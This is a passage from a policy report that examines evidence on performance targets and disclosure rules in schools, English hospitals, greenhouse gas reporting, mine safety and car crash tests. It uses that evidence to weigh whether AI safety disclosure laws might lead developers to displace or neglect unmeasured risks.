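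Teaching time was a poor guide to learning in the tested subjects too. Dee and colleagues cite earlier work that found the law raised fourth-grade maths scores by 0.23 standard deviations on a national test without stakes but didn't raise reading scores, although reading got most of the extra time. Outsiders who could count the hours an AI developer spent on self-harm testing before and after a law would likewise struggle to tell whether its chatbot had become less safe.

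### The four-hour target in England

In the early 2000s the British government set a target that no patient should wait more than four hours in an English emergency department. It was one of many targets for the National Health Service (NHS). From 2001 to 2005 the government also published a rating of zero to three stars for each NHS trust, the public body that runs one or more hospitals. Bevan and Hood (2006) describe this as naming and shaming in *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*

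Seven of the ten key targets were about waiting. A hospital that missed the key targets might lose its senior managers or have to merge with a more successful one, while a hospital with a good rating got more autonomy and better access to finance.

In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) point out that supporters of a target system have to assume that the part they measure can stand for the whole, and that problems of measurement and gaming don't matter. They compare England's targets, with their "element of terror", to Soviet planning, which worked at first and later collapsed.

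The first assumption could fail in an emergency department. Suppose one patient has waited three hours and fifty minutes with a sprained wrist, and another has waited four hours and ten minutes with chest pain. The second patient's wait has already exceeded the target, so only treating the first patient now would improve the hospital's figure. A doctor would probably still see the patient with chest pain first, but a manager worried about the star rating has a reason to prefer the opposite order.

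Kelman and Friedman, in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, tested whether hospitals behaved like this. They looked separately for displacement, which they call effort substitution, and for gaming. Using data from all 155 hospital trusts, they found that waiting times fell sharply between 2003 and 2006, and they found no evidence of any of the harmful side effects critics had predicted.

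This is the strongest result against displacement among the cases so far, because the study looked for displacement across a whole country where hospitals had a lot to lose. But every trust in England had the same target, so the study had no comparison group of English hospitals without it. The study could also detect side effects only where records existed, so it would have missed nurses spending less time reassuring frightened patients, for example.

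Other people have reported gaming. In an editorial on NHS targets, Edwards and Black (2023) describe departments moving patients to possibly unsuitable places just before the four hours were up. This stopped the clock, but some of those patients could then wait longer for treatment. Researchers found that at least four health boards in New Zealand, which had a six-hour target, had also gamed their figures, for example by discharging patients to short-stay units that existed only on paper, or by just stopping the clock.

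Both findings could be right. Practices in some departments may not show up in national figures, and a 2023 editorial is weak evidence of how common they were in 2006. As in nursing homes, the organisations being judged also recorded the data.

### Why emergency departments may have neglected less

England's emergency department target measured something closer to what people wanted than school test scores did. Patients dislike waiting, so a shorter wait is an improvement even if nothing else changes, though it doesn't show that they recovered better. A reading score matters mostly as a sign that a child can read, and a school can raise it by drilling students on what the exam happens to cover.

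Hospitals also had targets for more of their competing work than schools did. An emergency department could have shortened its waits by borrowing doctors and beds from planned surgery, but the government was also cutting the maximum wait for planned treatment, from 18 months in 2000 to six months in 2005. Managers who moved staff out of planned surgery would have risked missing that target. In most American schools, no comparable measure protected science or social studies. This is an inference from the design of the two systems, since nobody has compared them directly.

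Money alone doesn't explain the difference, because American schools also got more of it and still moved teaching time. In Chicago, schools on probation received extra resources and closer monitoring, but Jacob and a colleague found that these had no effect on reading or maths scores. In England, the extra access to finance went to hospitals that already did well, so it was partly a reward. However, a hospital can use money to open more beds or bring in more doctors overnight, while a school can't easily use it to lengthen the week.

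The strength of the sanctions doesn't explain the difference between the two cases either, since both threatened jobs. The multitask model predicts more displacement as the stakes rise, but England had high stakes and no measured displacement. This suggests that what else the government measured, and what the staff could share, mattered more than how strong the sanctions were.

### Publishing results without punishing anyone

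Most AI disclosure duties carry no sanction of this kind. Under the American laws, a developer that honestly reports worrying results and follows its framework pays no penalty. No state ranks the developers or replaces their managers. Applying the evidence from schools and hospitals to AI requires knowing how much of the response came from publication alone, but these studies mostly measure the combined effect of publication and punishment.

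Partial evidence from Chicago suggests that sanctions mattered a great deal. The city had given the Iowa test for years before 1996 while placing little emphasis on it, and scores were roughly flat. Scores rose once jobs and promotion depended on them, and rose most in the schools closest to probation. For example, sixth-graders in the lowest-scoring schools gained 0.16 standard deviations more in maths than similar pupils in the highest-scoring schools.

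But publication may have had some effect on its own. Illinois published the results of its state exam every year, and newspapers ran long articles comparing schools. Chicago's pupils were already catching up on that exam in the mid-1990s, and Jacob suggests that schools may have treated it as the important exam at the time. But in 1995 the state also began using the results to put weak schools on a watch list, so this case doesn't isolate the effect of publication.

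The countries of the United Kingdom shared a target for ambulance response times, but only England included it in the star ratings that publicly embarrassed services. England met the target and the others missed it by wide margins, so the target alone evidently wasn't enough. But English managers' jobs were at stake as well as their reputations, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from embarrassment.

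A star rating is also much easier to act on than a system card. Anyone can understand that the local hospital got no stars, but a reader comparing two developers' reports on biological weapons usually can't tell which model is safer. Because readers put so little pressure on developers, the laws may have little effect on safety work, whether reported or unreported. That could change if newspapers or customers began to rank developers. A developer can also create its own sanction by promising in its framework to hold back a model that crosses a threshold.

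These studies show that public bodies such as schools and hospitals shift their effort when someone judges them by a number. A government AI evaluator might do the same if ministers judged it by how many models it had tested for weapons risks. There is less evidence about agencies that receive reports, such as California's emergency office. In England, critics argued that the hospital regulator centrally monitored only total time in the emergency department, and that this kept a "single target culture" going after other quality indicators had been introduced. If the critics were right, officials had narrowed their attention as the hospitals had, but nobody seems to have measured this.

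## Greenhouse gas reporting

In 2010 the United States began requiring companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, and Britain followed in 2013. Neither rule limited emissions or penalised high ones, so both are more like AI disclosure laws than school or hospital targets are. Reported emissions fell by roughly 7 or 8 per cent under each rule. But both rules left out some emissions, and some researchers have found that firms let those grow.

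### The American programme

The Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program covers industrial sites, such as power plants and cement works, that emit at least 25,000 tonnes of greenhouse gases a year. Each site reports its emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which publishes them on a searchable map. According to Yang, Muller and Liang's *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* (2021), about 8,000 sites report, and they produce about half of American emissions. A site must start reporting if its emissions rise to the threshold, and it can stop after several years well below it.

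The programme's future is uncertain. EPA's *Reconsideration of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* (September 2025) proposed to end reporting for most types of source and suspend it for the rest until reporting year 2034. EPA hasn't finalised the proposal, so reporting is still required, but it has twice postponed the deadline for 2025 emissions. EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026) moved the deadline from March to October 2026. National Law Review's *States Continue to Expand GHG Reporting as EPA Delays Federal Requirements Again* (2026) reports that EPA moved it again on 14 October, to 10 March 2027, and that two environmental groups sued eight days later. Some businesses have asked EPA to keep all or part of the programme.

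### Power plants above and below the threshold

Yang and colleagues studied the power industry because the government already had pre-2010 emissions figures for plants of all sizes. Those figures were public but hard to find and use. The study therefore measures what happened when already public emissions figures became prominent.

From 2004 to 2018, the researchers followed 2,055 plants that burned coal, oil or gas. They used difference-in-differences to compare emission rates, in pounds of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour of electricity, at plants in the programme and plants outside it. After 2010 the rate at covered plants fell by 7.1 per cent relative to the others, or about 130 pounds per megawatt-hour at an average covered plant. Other versions of the calculation gave falls of about 4 to 10 per cent.

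Covered plants that burned coal or oil became much more likely to switch their main fuel. Natural gas also became cheap relative to coal in these years, which could have caused some of the switching. Yang and colleagues answer that cheap gas wouldn't make a coal plant just above the threshold more likely to switch than one just below it. That argument works for plants near the threshold, but their estimate compares all covered plants with all uncovered ones, which differ enormously in size. At the sample's average emission rate, a plant reaches the 25,000-tonne threshold with a steady output of only about 3 megawatts. Cheap gas may well have encouraged switching more at large coal plants than at small oil-fired generators.

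### What happened at the plants that didn't report

A power company can improve its published figures by burning cleaner fuel at its covered plants or by shifting dirtier generation to plants that don't report. The latest version of Yang, Muller and Liang's study, in the *Journal of Accounting, Auditing & Finance*, still finds a 7 per cent fall at covered plants but reports that it "no longer holds at the firm level". They conclude that companies owning both kinds of plant moved emissions to the uncovered ones. The effect sizes in the table come from the study's 2021 version.

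| Comparison | Estimated change in emission rate |
|---|---|
| Covered plants against uncovered plants | −7% |
| All plants of firms with at least one covered plant, against firms with none | +7% (not significant) |
| Only the uncovered plants of those firms, against firms with no covered plant | +25% (weakly significant) |
| The same, without comparing each firm with its own past | +56% |

The last three rows rest on very few comparison firms. Only about 7 per cent of the 744 yearly records in the firm-level data, or about 50, come from firms with no covered plant. The estimate for whole firms is therefore so imprecise that it is consistent with anything from a fall of about 7 per cent to a rise of more than 20 per cent. Yang and colleagues interpret the lack of a clear fall as a sign that emissions moved, but a real fall could also have gone undetected with so few comparison firms.

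The figures also measure emissions per megawatt-hour, not total tonnes. If a company moved generation from a large coal plant to a small gas plant, the small plant would emit more in total, but its rate needn't rise. A small plant that runs less often and starts up less efficiently could have a higher rate while emitting less. A 25 per cent rise in the rate is consistent with companies moving their dirtiest generation to these plants, but it doesn't show directly that they did.

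Measured in tonnes, the shift can't have cancelled the improvement at a typical firm. A cut of 130 pounds per megawatt-hour saves about 78,000 tonnes a year at a plant with the sample's average output. The average firm in the sample owned about four covered plants and between one and two uncovered ones. An uncovered plant can't emit more than about 25,000 tonnes a year without having to report, so the uncovered plants could have added only a fraction of what the covered ones saved. This rough calculation assumes that the 7 per cent fall is real and leaves out firms that sold plants.

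The fall at covered plants also doesn't depend on companies' uncovered plants getting dirtier. It was still 6.4 per cent when Yang and colleagues removed those uncovered plants from the comparison.

Bauckloh, Klein and colleagues studied the same programme at the firm level. Affected firms reduced their carbon intensity, meaning emissions relative to the size of the business, more than unaffected firms did, but they didn't reduce their absolute emissions more. The two studies disagree about whether firms became cleaner per unit of activity, and neither found that affected firms cut their total emissions. There is reasonable evidence for some displacement between plants, but the 25 and 56 per cent figures are too unreliable to use as estimates of its size.

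### Learning from other firms' figures

Most industrial sites outside the power sector had never published their emissions, so the programme produced new information about them. In *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, Tomar (2023) compared these sites with Canadian ones, which had been publishing since 2004. He estimates that the American sites cut emissions by 7.9 per cent after EPA published the first figures in January 2012.

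His tests suggest that firms didn't reduce their reported emissions simply by producing less or moving production abroad. They increased capital spending, which is consistent with investment in cleaner equipment. They could still have moved some work to smaller American sites below the reporting threshold, as Yang and colleagues suspected power companies had done.

Tomar's explanation is that managers looked up their rivals' figures. EPA often publishes details for a single boiler or furnace, so a cement maker could find out that a competitor was getting by with much less carbon and work out roughly how. He offers four kinds of evidence for this:

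- Differences in emissions between sites in the same industry shrank by 20 to 31 per cent.
- Sites that looked bad beside their peers later cut more. This held only when he ranked them using figures that were public at the time, and not when he used newer figures that managers couldn't yet have seen.
- Firms that often looked up their rivals' financial filings cut more than other firms.
- Cuts were largest where sites had started with less similar production methods, and so had more to learn from each other. Sites then became more like their cleaner peers.

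The second is the most convincing. If dirty sites had improved for an unrelated reason, such as old equipment wearing out, it shouldn't have mattered whether the figures showing they were dirty were public yet.

Peer comparison can also make it easier to work on reported problems, since a manager who can see how a rival solved one needs less time to find a solution. That leaves staff more time for other work, including unreported problems. But managers can learn from rivals' figures only if firms calculate them in much the same way, as they do for carbon dioxide. The need for comparable figures is one of the stronger arguments for naming common AI evaluations.

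The cuts were larger at sites in states whose senators favoured action on climate change, and at sites whose owners had given campaign money to their representative in the House. Tomar infers that firms were worried about future laws. He found no strong evidence of pressure from investors, customers or the general public. Yang and colleagues credit shareholders, because plants belonging to S&P 500 companies cut their emission rates more than others did. The two studies cover different industries, so both explanations could be right.

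Sites began measuring their emissions in 2010 and reported them to EPA before it published any data. Tomar estimated what they had emitted in 2008 and 2009 and found no significant fall when measurement began. This result is less certain than the 7.9 per cent figure because nobody had measured the earlier emissions. But it suggests that reporting to the regulator had little effect on emissions until rivals and politicians could see the numbers too.

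### Britain's rule for listed companies

The British mandate applies to a whole company rather than a single site. From October 2013, companies incorporated in Britain and listed on a major exchange had to publish the emissions from their own operations and from the energy they bought. These figures cover the company's operations worldwide, so moving emissions from one factory to another doesn't lower the total. Companies also had to publish the ratio of their emissions to a measure of activity, such as sales.

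Companies didn't have to report emissions from making the goods and services they bought. The government had asked for views on this. Supporters of including suppliers warned that companies would otherwise outsource their emissions. Of those who replied, 86 per cent wanted at least some reporting of this kind, but most were individuals responding to a campaign by the charity Christian Aid. Only 20 per cent of the companies, investors and trade associations agreed. The government decided the cost to business would be too high.

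Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance*, found that companies subject to the mandate cut their emissions by about 8 per cent relative to listed companies elsewhere in Europe. They used emissions figures that industrial sites had to submit under Europe's carbon market, and matched each site to its owner, so a company couldn't produce the fall just by changing how it wrote its annual report. Both groups were also subject to the same carbon market, whose rules changed in 2013. Gross profit margins didn't change significantly.

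Jouvenot and Krueger (2019), in *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure*, put the fall in emissions at about 16 per cent, twice Downar and colleagues' estimate. They relied on figures that firms had volunteered and on estimates by data companies, so Downar and colleagues' estimate is probably more reliable. But it covers only sites in the European carbon market. Downar and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule out a shift in emissions to the same companies' sites outside Europe, though they cite earlier research that found no such shift between countries. The British regulations also introduced other reporting duties, including broader environmental ones, which might have contributed to the fall.

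### Did British firms hand their emissions to suppliers?

Deng, Hung and Wang (2024), in *The Effect of Mandatory Carbon Disclosure Along Global Supply Chains*, looked at emissions that the British rule didn't cover. They compared 321 British companies with 522 from the European Economic Area over about five years before the rule and five after. The British companies' own emissions and those from purchased energy fell relative to the European companies'. Their suppliers' emissions rose by an estimated 4.3 per cent, and the total didn't change significantly.

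Companies rarely published supplier emissions, so a data firm, S&P Trucost, estimated them. Critics say these estimates mostly follow a company's size, growth and industry. Deng and colleagues therefore also examined the direct emissions of listed suppliers, which are easier to measure. After the rule, emissions rose at foreign suppliers of British companies and fell at foreign suppliers that served only the comparison companies. Emissions also fell at British suppliers, which had to report their own emissions under the same rule.

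Suppliers could have polluted more for reasons unrelated to the rule, and Deng and colleagues checked several of these. Before 2013, emissions from British companies' suppliers hadn't been rising faster than those from the comparison companies' suppliers. The results held when they reweighted the comparison companies to resemble the British ones, dropped the companies that had already been reporting voluntarily, and left out Ireland because of its carbon tax. They found no effect when they reran the analysis as if the rule had begun in 2010.

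They also found that the shift was stronger at companies with high direct emissions, which had more reason to make it, and at those with few environmental policies and little ownership by pension funds and similar investors, which had less to stop them. Emissions rose more at suppliers with a larger share of British customers and longer relationships with them. An unrelated boom in foreign manufacturing would be unlikely to follow this pattern so closely.

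But these checks don't show how much of the 4.3 per cent rise came from outsourcing. A typical British company in the sample emitted about 24,000 tonnes itself, and its suppliers emitted about 157,000 on its behalf. A 4.3 per cent rise in the suppliers' emissions is about 6,800 tonnes, while the 8 per cent cut that Downar and colleagues estimated in the company's own emissions is only about 1,900. Moving production could explain the whole rise only if suppliers emitted several times as much as the companies had for the same production, or if the companies outsourced far more than the fall in their own emissions suggests.

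Growth could account for some of the difference. The British companies' sales rose relative to the others', and their supplier emissions stayed about the same in proportion to sales. Deng and colleagues argue that sales rose because the companies paid suppliers more to take over polluting work and passed on the higher prices. But companies that sold more goods would also buy more, and their suppliers would emit more even if no one were trying to improve a published figure. The suppliers' own emissions are better evidence of outsourcing, although the researchers couldn't see which goods had moved and had to leave out private suppliers, where a shift would be easiest to hide.

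Other researchers haven't found the same rise. According to Deng and colleagues, Jouvenot and Krueger saw no change in supplier emissions, but studied only British companies that had reported voluntarily. Tan, Luo and Su, in *Mandatory GHG Disclosure and Corporate Emissions*, compared disclosure rules across countries and found that supplier emissions fell along with direct ones. They interpret this as an improvement rather than a shift of emissions to suppliers. It's plausible that some British companies outsourced emissions, but disclosure rules don't generally seem to have this effect.

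### Moving a harm and neglecting another one

When a company moves emissions to a supplier, the overall effect is easier to assess than when a nursing home treats pain better but leaves its residents lonelier. Pain and loneliness are hard to weigh against each other, but a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever it comes from. Anyone with figures for both reported and unreported emissions can add them up. If reported emissions fall by 10,000 tonnes and unreported ones rise by 10,000, the reporting rule has achieved nothing for the climate.

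Neglect and displacement also have different causes. A shortage of staff can lead to neglect, but a company with plenty of engineers may still move emissions because that can be cheaper than cutting them. Similarly, a well-staffed nursing home could still switch drugs. Moving emissions is displacement, and it is also gaming if the total doesn't fall.

Extending emissions reporting to suppliers is easier than reporting something that has no good unit, such as residents' loneliness. A government can count suppliers' emissions in the same tonnes, even if collecting the figures is expensive. There is some evidence that asking suppliers for these figures reduces emissions. Deng (2025) found in *The Effect of Customer Demand for Carbon Disclosures along Supply Chains* that suppliers cut their own direct emissions after customers joined a programme that asks suppliers to disclose them. Those customers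 chose to join, so they may have been pressing suppliers in other ways too.

### Possible boundaries in AI

An AI developer might similarly move risky work to places where the law requires less disclosure. This is a hypothesis, and studies of carbon emissions aren't evidence that any developer has done it.

A developer could avoid the legal threshold by training a model with slightly less computing power, or by building several smaller models. Splitting the training into stages shouldn't help, because the American laws count later fine-tuning. Staying below the threshold might reduce the danger, since a model trained with less computing power is usually less capable, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it is emitted. The threshold would matter more if developers learned to get the same dangerous capabilities from less computing power.

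A developer could also keep its most capable model for internal use. The American laws cover this, but developers give state officials the summaries of those risks in confidence. Tomar's result for the years before EPA published its figures is a reason to doubt that confidential summaries alone would change much. However, an official who reads about a dangerous internal model can ask questions, whereas EPA collected figures under a programme that set no limits on emissions.

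Outside contractors would be the closest match to the British companies' suppliers. A large developer might pay a smaller company to train a specialised model or run a hazardous experiment. The revenue test includes affiliates, so a subsidiary wouldn't escape it, but an independent contractor might fall below it. To find out whether developers outsource such work, researchers would need to see the contractors' work as well as the developers' reports, just as Deng and colleagues had to look at the suppliers' emissions.

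## Mine safety records and car crash tests

In 2010 the United States also began requiring listed companies that own mines to put safety records in their financial reports. Injuries at those mines fell by about 13 per cent, and the mines seem to have diverted at least part of the extra safety effort from production. Car makers responded more narrowly to a crash test that a private group introduced in 2012. Several strengthened the driver's side, which the group tested, and left the passenger's side weaker.

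### Safety records that were already public

In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Senator Jay Rockefeller responded by adding a section on mine safety to the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mostly about the financial industry. The section applies to companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator. According to the SEC's *Mine Safety Disclosure* (2011), these companies must list certain safety violations, related penalties and legal actions, and any deaths at their mines. They must also announce an "imminent danger order" within four business days. Inspectors issue these orders when a hazard could kill or badly injure someone before the mine can fix it. Mondaq's *SEC Issues Final Rules Regarding Mine Safety Disclosure Requirements* reports that activists wanted a longer list, but the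 SEC largely kept to the wording of the statute.

Almost none of this information was new. The Mine Safety and Health Administration, which inspects American mines, had posted it online since 2000. But few people visited the site, and a mine's owner often appeared there under the name of a subsidiary. As with the power plants, the law mainly made existing figures easier to notice.

*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) used difference-in-differences to measure the effect. Using data from 2002 to 2013, it compared about 2,700 mines belonging to 151 SEC-registered companies with the roughly 23,500 other mines in the inspectors' database, whose owners didn't have to report to investors. The table converts some of the paper's estimates into percentages.

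| Outcome | In the financial reports? | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Citations for serious violations, per inspection hour | Yes | −21% |
| Citations for less serious violations, per inspection hour | No | −6% |
| All citations, per inspection hour | Partly | −11% |
| Serious injuries, per hour worked | Deaths only | −13% |
| Coal produced, per hour worked | No | −7% |

A serious injury here is one that kills or permanently disables a miner or keeps him off work for at least a week. In one version of the estimate, injuries fell by about 0.2 a year for every 100 full-time workers, or one a year in a workforce of 500. The published version of the study, *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017), also reports fewer citations and injuries, and lower productivity.

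Mines with listed owners were bigger than the comparison mines and more likely to produce coal. Gilje and Wittry (2021), in *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, also found that coal mine safety gets worse under listed ownership. Steady differences like these wouldn't distort the result, because Christensen and colleagues compared each mine with its own past. The two groups had also followed similar trends before 2010, and they responded similarly to a 2006 safety law that was passed after another disaster and covered every mine. When the researchers reweighted the comparison mines to match on size and type, the fall in citations shrank by about a quarter and the fall in injuries hardly changed.

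Investors seem to have supplied some of the pressure. Before the law, share prices barely moved in the days after an imminent danger order appeared on the inspectors' website. Once companies had to announce the orders themselves, their shares lost an average of 0.7 per cent relative to the market over five trading days, though this is only weakly significant. Mutual funds also cut their holdings more than twice as much as they had when an order appeared only on the website. Christensen and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to private firms. An AI developer without traded shares would not face a fall in its share price after publishing a worrying system card.

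### Effort taken from production

Christensen and colleagues estimated that output per hour at the affected coal mines fell by 7.1 per cent. At that rate, a mine that used to dig 4 tons an hour would now dig about 3.7, so 1,000 tons would take 269 hours of work instead of 250. The researchers can't tell how miners spent the extra 19 hours, but if they spent them checking roofs or waiting for machine repairs, the fall in output would reflect safer mining.

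Wages make up only about an eighth of a typical coal mine's revenue on the researchers' assumptions, so the 7 per cent fall in productivity raised labour costs by about 0.9 per cent of revenue. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* understates the fall in productivity by giving it as 0.9 per cent.

The productivity estimate is less certain than the injury estimate. It covers only coal mines and starts in 2006, and after the reweighting it fell to about 6 per cent and was only weakly significant. But other research on coal mines has found a similar trade-off. *Workplace Safety and Worker Productivity* (2020) examined mines after inspectors cited them for a "flagrant" violation, which can cost the owner $220,000. Injuries fell by 20 per cent and productivity by 6 per cent. The lost output was worth 1.3 times the savings from fewer injuries, though any such comparison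 depends on the dollar value assigned to an injury.

In the worked example of the multitask model, a firm divided its effort between two kinds of safety work. A mine can also improve its safety record by taking time from digging coal, which leaves its other safety work intact. AI developers could similarly delay a release by two weeks, or give testers computing time that would otherwise go to training the next model. Whether they would do so depends partly on how much they would have to give up. The mines could evidently bear a cost of 0.9 per cent of revenue, but a developer that expects a rival to launch first may be unwilling to accept even a short delay.

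### Whether the mines neglected other risks

The study could detect only some kinds of neglect. The less serious violations provide the best check, because companies didn't have to include them in their financial reports. If managers had moved safety staff from small problems to big ones, citations for small problems should have risen, but they fell by about 6 per cent.

That fall also counts against another explanation, that inspectors went easier on listed companies because a serious citation had become more embarrassing. An inspector who wanted to spare a company would probably have recorded a serious violation as a less serious one, which would have raised the second figure. Serious citations did fall more than the others, so a little of this may have happened, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

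Injuries are an even broader check, since almost anything in a mine can hurt a miner. Companies had to include deaths in their financial reports but not other injuries, so the fall in injuries looks like spillover from their work to avoid citations.

But the researchers left out minor injuries, because mines may not record them honestly, so a rise in sprains and cuts wouldn't have shown up. Lung disease from coal dust takes years to develop, and the data end three and a half years after the law passed. The researchers also didn't look at harm outside the mine, such as polluted streams. If a manager took people off water treatment to fix machine guards, the study would show only the improvement in safety.

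Companies could also have improved their records by selling or closing dangerous mines. Christensen and colleagues found no sign that listed companies sold their most dangerous mines to private owners more often after 2010. The companies did become about 4 per cent more likely, relative to private owners, to close a mine with a very high injury rate. Closing such a mine protects its miners unless they move to a more dangerous one.

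### A crash test on one side of the car

Car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a private American nonprofit that crashes new cars, rates them good, acceptable, marginal or poor, and gives awards to the best. Its ratings resemble a named evaluation in that the test behind each score is publicly known. But they are not mandatory disclosure, because no law requires car makers to take part or report the results.

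In 2012 IIHS introduced the small overlap test, in which a car hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles an hour with only the outer quarter of its front, on the driver's side, as if clipping a tree or a pole. The impact misses the main structure that protects people in most frontal crashes. Government regulators don't run this test, and many car makers weren't ready for it, according to Green Car Reports' *2015 Toyota RAV4, IIHS small front overlap crash test*. By mid-2016, 13 manufacturers had adapted by changing the structure of 97 models, and nearly three-quarters of those earned a good rating, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016).

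IIHS engineers then ran passenger-side crash tests on seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings. Only one did well enough for a good rating. In the table, intrusion is how far the crash pushed the car's structure into the space where people sit.

| Model | Provisional passenger-side rating | Passenger's side compared with driver's side |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Similar |
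| 2015 Buick Encore | Acceptable | Nearly identical structure, but the dummy's head slid between the airbags |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Acceptable | Similar |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | Looked the same, but had much more intrusion |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Marginal | Looked the same, but had much more intrusion |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Marginal | Visibly different, with 10 inches more intrusion |
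| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Poor | Visibly different, with 13 inches more intrusion |

The Rogue's door hinge pillar tore off, and the RAV4's door came open, which could throw a passenger out. The Forester and CX-5 are more worrying because their gaps are harder to spot by inspection. Their makers had probably used stronger or slightly thicker metal on the driver's side only, and an engineer can't see a few extra millimetres of steel just by taking off the bumper cover.

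Car makers had some legitimate reasons for building the two sides differently. Cars on the road always carry a driver but often have no front passenger. The supports for the steering wheel and pedals also stiffen the driver's side of any car. A Hyundai spokesman said in *Driver, Passenger May Not Get Same Crash Protection* that his company aimed for equal protection but might use different designs to achieve it, and the Tucson's result supports his claim. IIHS had also encouraged manufacturers to improve the driver's side first if that let them upgrade more models quickly.

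Those reasons don't make the gap harmless. More than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in the United States in 2014, though IIHS doesn't say how many of them died in small overlap crashes. Seven small SUVs are also too few to show how common the problem was across the market.

### Neglect without displacement

These tests don't show that passengers became less safe. IIHS compared the two sides of each car within a single model year, and as with Chicago's science scores, a gap alone doesn't show that the passenger side got worse. Toyota could have produced the RAV4's 13 inches of extra intrusion just by strengthening the driver's side.

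That is the most likely explanation, since IIHS's research on redesigned cars found that manufacturers mostly strengthened the occupant compartment. If so, manufacturers neglected the passenger's side, leaving it as it was while they improved the tested side. The driver of a redesigned car is then safer than before and the passenger is no worse off, so the test did good overall, even if less than it could have.

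Car makers seem unlikely to have strengthened both sides without the IIHS test, because so many of them hadn't prepared for this kind of crash at all before the testing began. One could still argue for displacement if they would have done so.

A disclosure rule that neglects a risk calls for a different response from one that displaces work on it. If reporting on biological weapons leaves self-harm testing unchanged, people concerned about self-harm can ask for another rule. If the reporting takes testers away from self-harm, the first rule has done damage that must be weighed against its benefits.

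### Passenger ratings and the back seat

IIHS said in 2016 that it might start rating the passenger's side the following year, and it did. The first ratings, in October 2017, covered midsize cars, and none had a poor or marginal structure, according to The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017). The most urgent remaining problem was head protection for passengers, which needed better airbags and belts. Automakers may have responded quickly to the 2016 warning, but midsize cars are not small SUVs, some of them may have had strong passenger sides all along, and a new body structure usually takes longer than 16 months to design.

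Protection in the back seat had fallen behind over a much longer period. IIHS has run its moderate overlap test, in which 40 per cent of the car's front hits the barrier, since 1995, but for decades it put a dummy only in the driver's seat. IIHS's *New crash test spotlights lagging protection for rear passengers* says that people in the back used to be much less likely to die in this kind of crash than people in the front. In cars from model year 2007 onwards, belted passengers in the back have a 46 per cent higher risk of fatal injury than those in front.

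IIHS's *Small cars falter in updated moderate overlap crash test* explains that the back seat hasn't become less safe, even though the change in relative risk looks like displacement. Front seats improved because they got better airbags and belts, which manufacturers rarely fit in the back. As an invented example, suppose that a type of crash used to kill 10 of every 10,000 people in the front and 7.3 of every 10,000 in the back. If better equipment cuts the front figure to 5 and nothing changes in the back, the back seat goes from 27 per cent safer than the front to 46 per cent more dangerous, although its death rate is the same.

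In 2022 IIHS added a second dummy, the size of a small woman or a 12-year-old, behind the driver in its overlap crash test. Only 2 of the first 15 small SUVs earned a good rating, according to *Revised Crash Test Highlights SUVs’ Lagging Rear Passenger Protection*. TFLcar's *Most Midsize SUVs Fail the IIHS’ New Rear Passenger-Focused Overlap Crash Test* (2023) reports good ratings for 4 of 13 midsize SUVs, and Kelley Blue Book's *Midsize Cars Struggle With New Rear Seat Safety Test* reports one for 1 of 7 midsize cars. None of the five small cars earned a good rating, although *Backseat Dangers* notes that all five had earned one on the original test.

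### Why the mines and the cars turned out differently

Inspectors can cite a mine for breaking any of many rules, so a company that wants a clean record has to attend to most of them. The small overlap test is narrower, involving one speed, one barrier and one corner of the car. Car makers could also predict their results more precisely than mining companies could. An engineer can crash prototypes into a copy of the IIHS barrier until the score is good, while a mine manager knows the rules but not which faults an inspector will find on a given day.

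It also matters whether a firm can improve the measured part without improving the rest. Thicker steel in the left door pillar doesn't strengthen the right one, and leaving it out on the right saves money and weight. Many precautions in a mine can't be limited to the measured part. A supervisor who slows the work down to avoid a serious violation will probably prevent some minor ones too. In the multitask model, mine safety tasks seem to be complements, while the two sides of a car are close to unrelated. When tasks are unrelated, firms neglect the unmeasured one but don't shift effort away from it, which fits the evidence from the crash tests.

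A second set of crashes supports this account. In 2016 IIHS also ran the older moderate overlap test on the passenger's side of two of the same models, the CR-V and the RAV4. Both did well enough for a good rating, even though the RAV4 had been the worst performer in the small overlap test on that side. IIHS wasn't surprised, because countries that drive on the left run the moderate test on the other side, and manufacturers sell the same models there. Nobody else ran the small overlap test, so no one was testing cars for its mirror image. Two cars are not much evidence, and the moderate test is easier to pass, but the comparison holds the model constant.

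A fixed AI test could leave similar gaps. If a rule named one set of English questions about dangerous biology, a developer could train its model to refuse dangerous requests in English and score well without ever checking Swahili. The improvement in English might be real, just as the RAV4's driver really was better protected, but how far it carried over to Swahili would depend on how the model works.

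Broad measures also have a weakness, because the events they count may be rare. The median mine recorded no serious injuries in a given year, so one year without any is weak evidence of a mine's safety. A regulator could ask AI developers to count everyday harms, such as users who report a dangerous answer about medication. But it can't wait to count engineered pandemics, so it has to rely on tests for the disasters named in the new laws.

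### What it costs to keep adding tests

IIHS dealt with each gap by adding a test and keeping the old ones. This works in that manufacturers respond to each new test, and the driver-side small overlap test was worth having even on its own. *Mid-Size Sedans Struggle to Protect Rear-Seat Occupants in Revised Crash Test* cites a study that links the small overlap test to a 12 per cent reduction in deaths from frontal crashes.

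The main drawback is delay. Drivers got a rating in 2012, front-seat passengers got the equivalent five years later, and rear passengers waited 27 years after the moderate overlap test began. The rear dummy still sits only behind the driver and represents a small person, so a large man behind the front passenger depends on improvements made for someone of a different size in a different seat.

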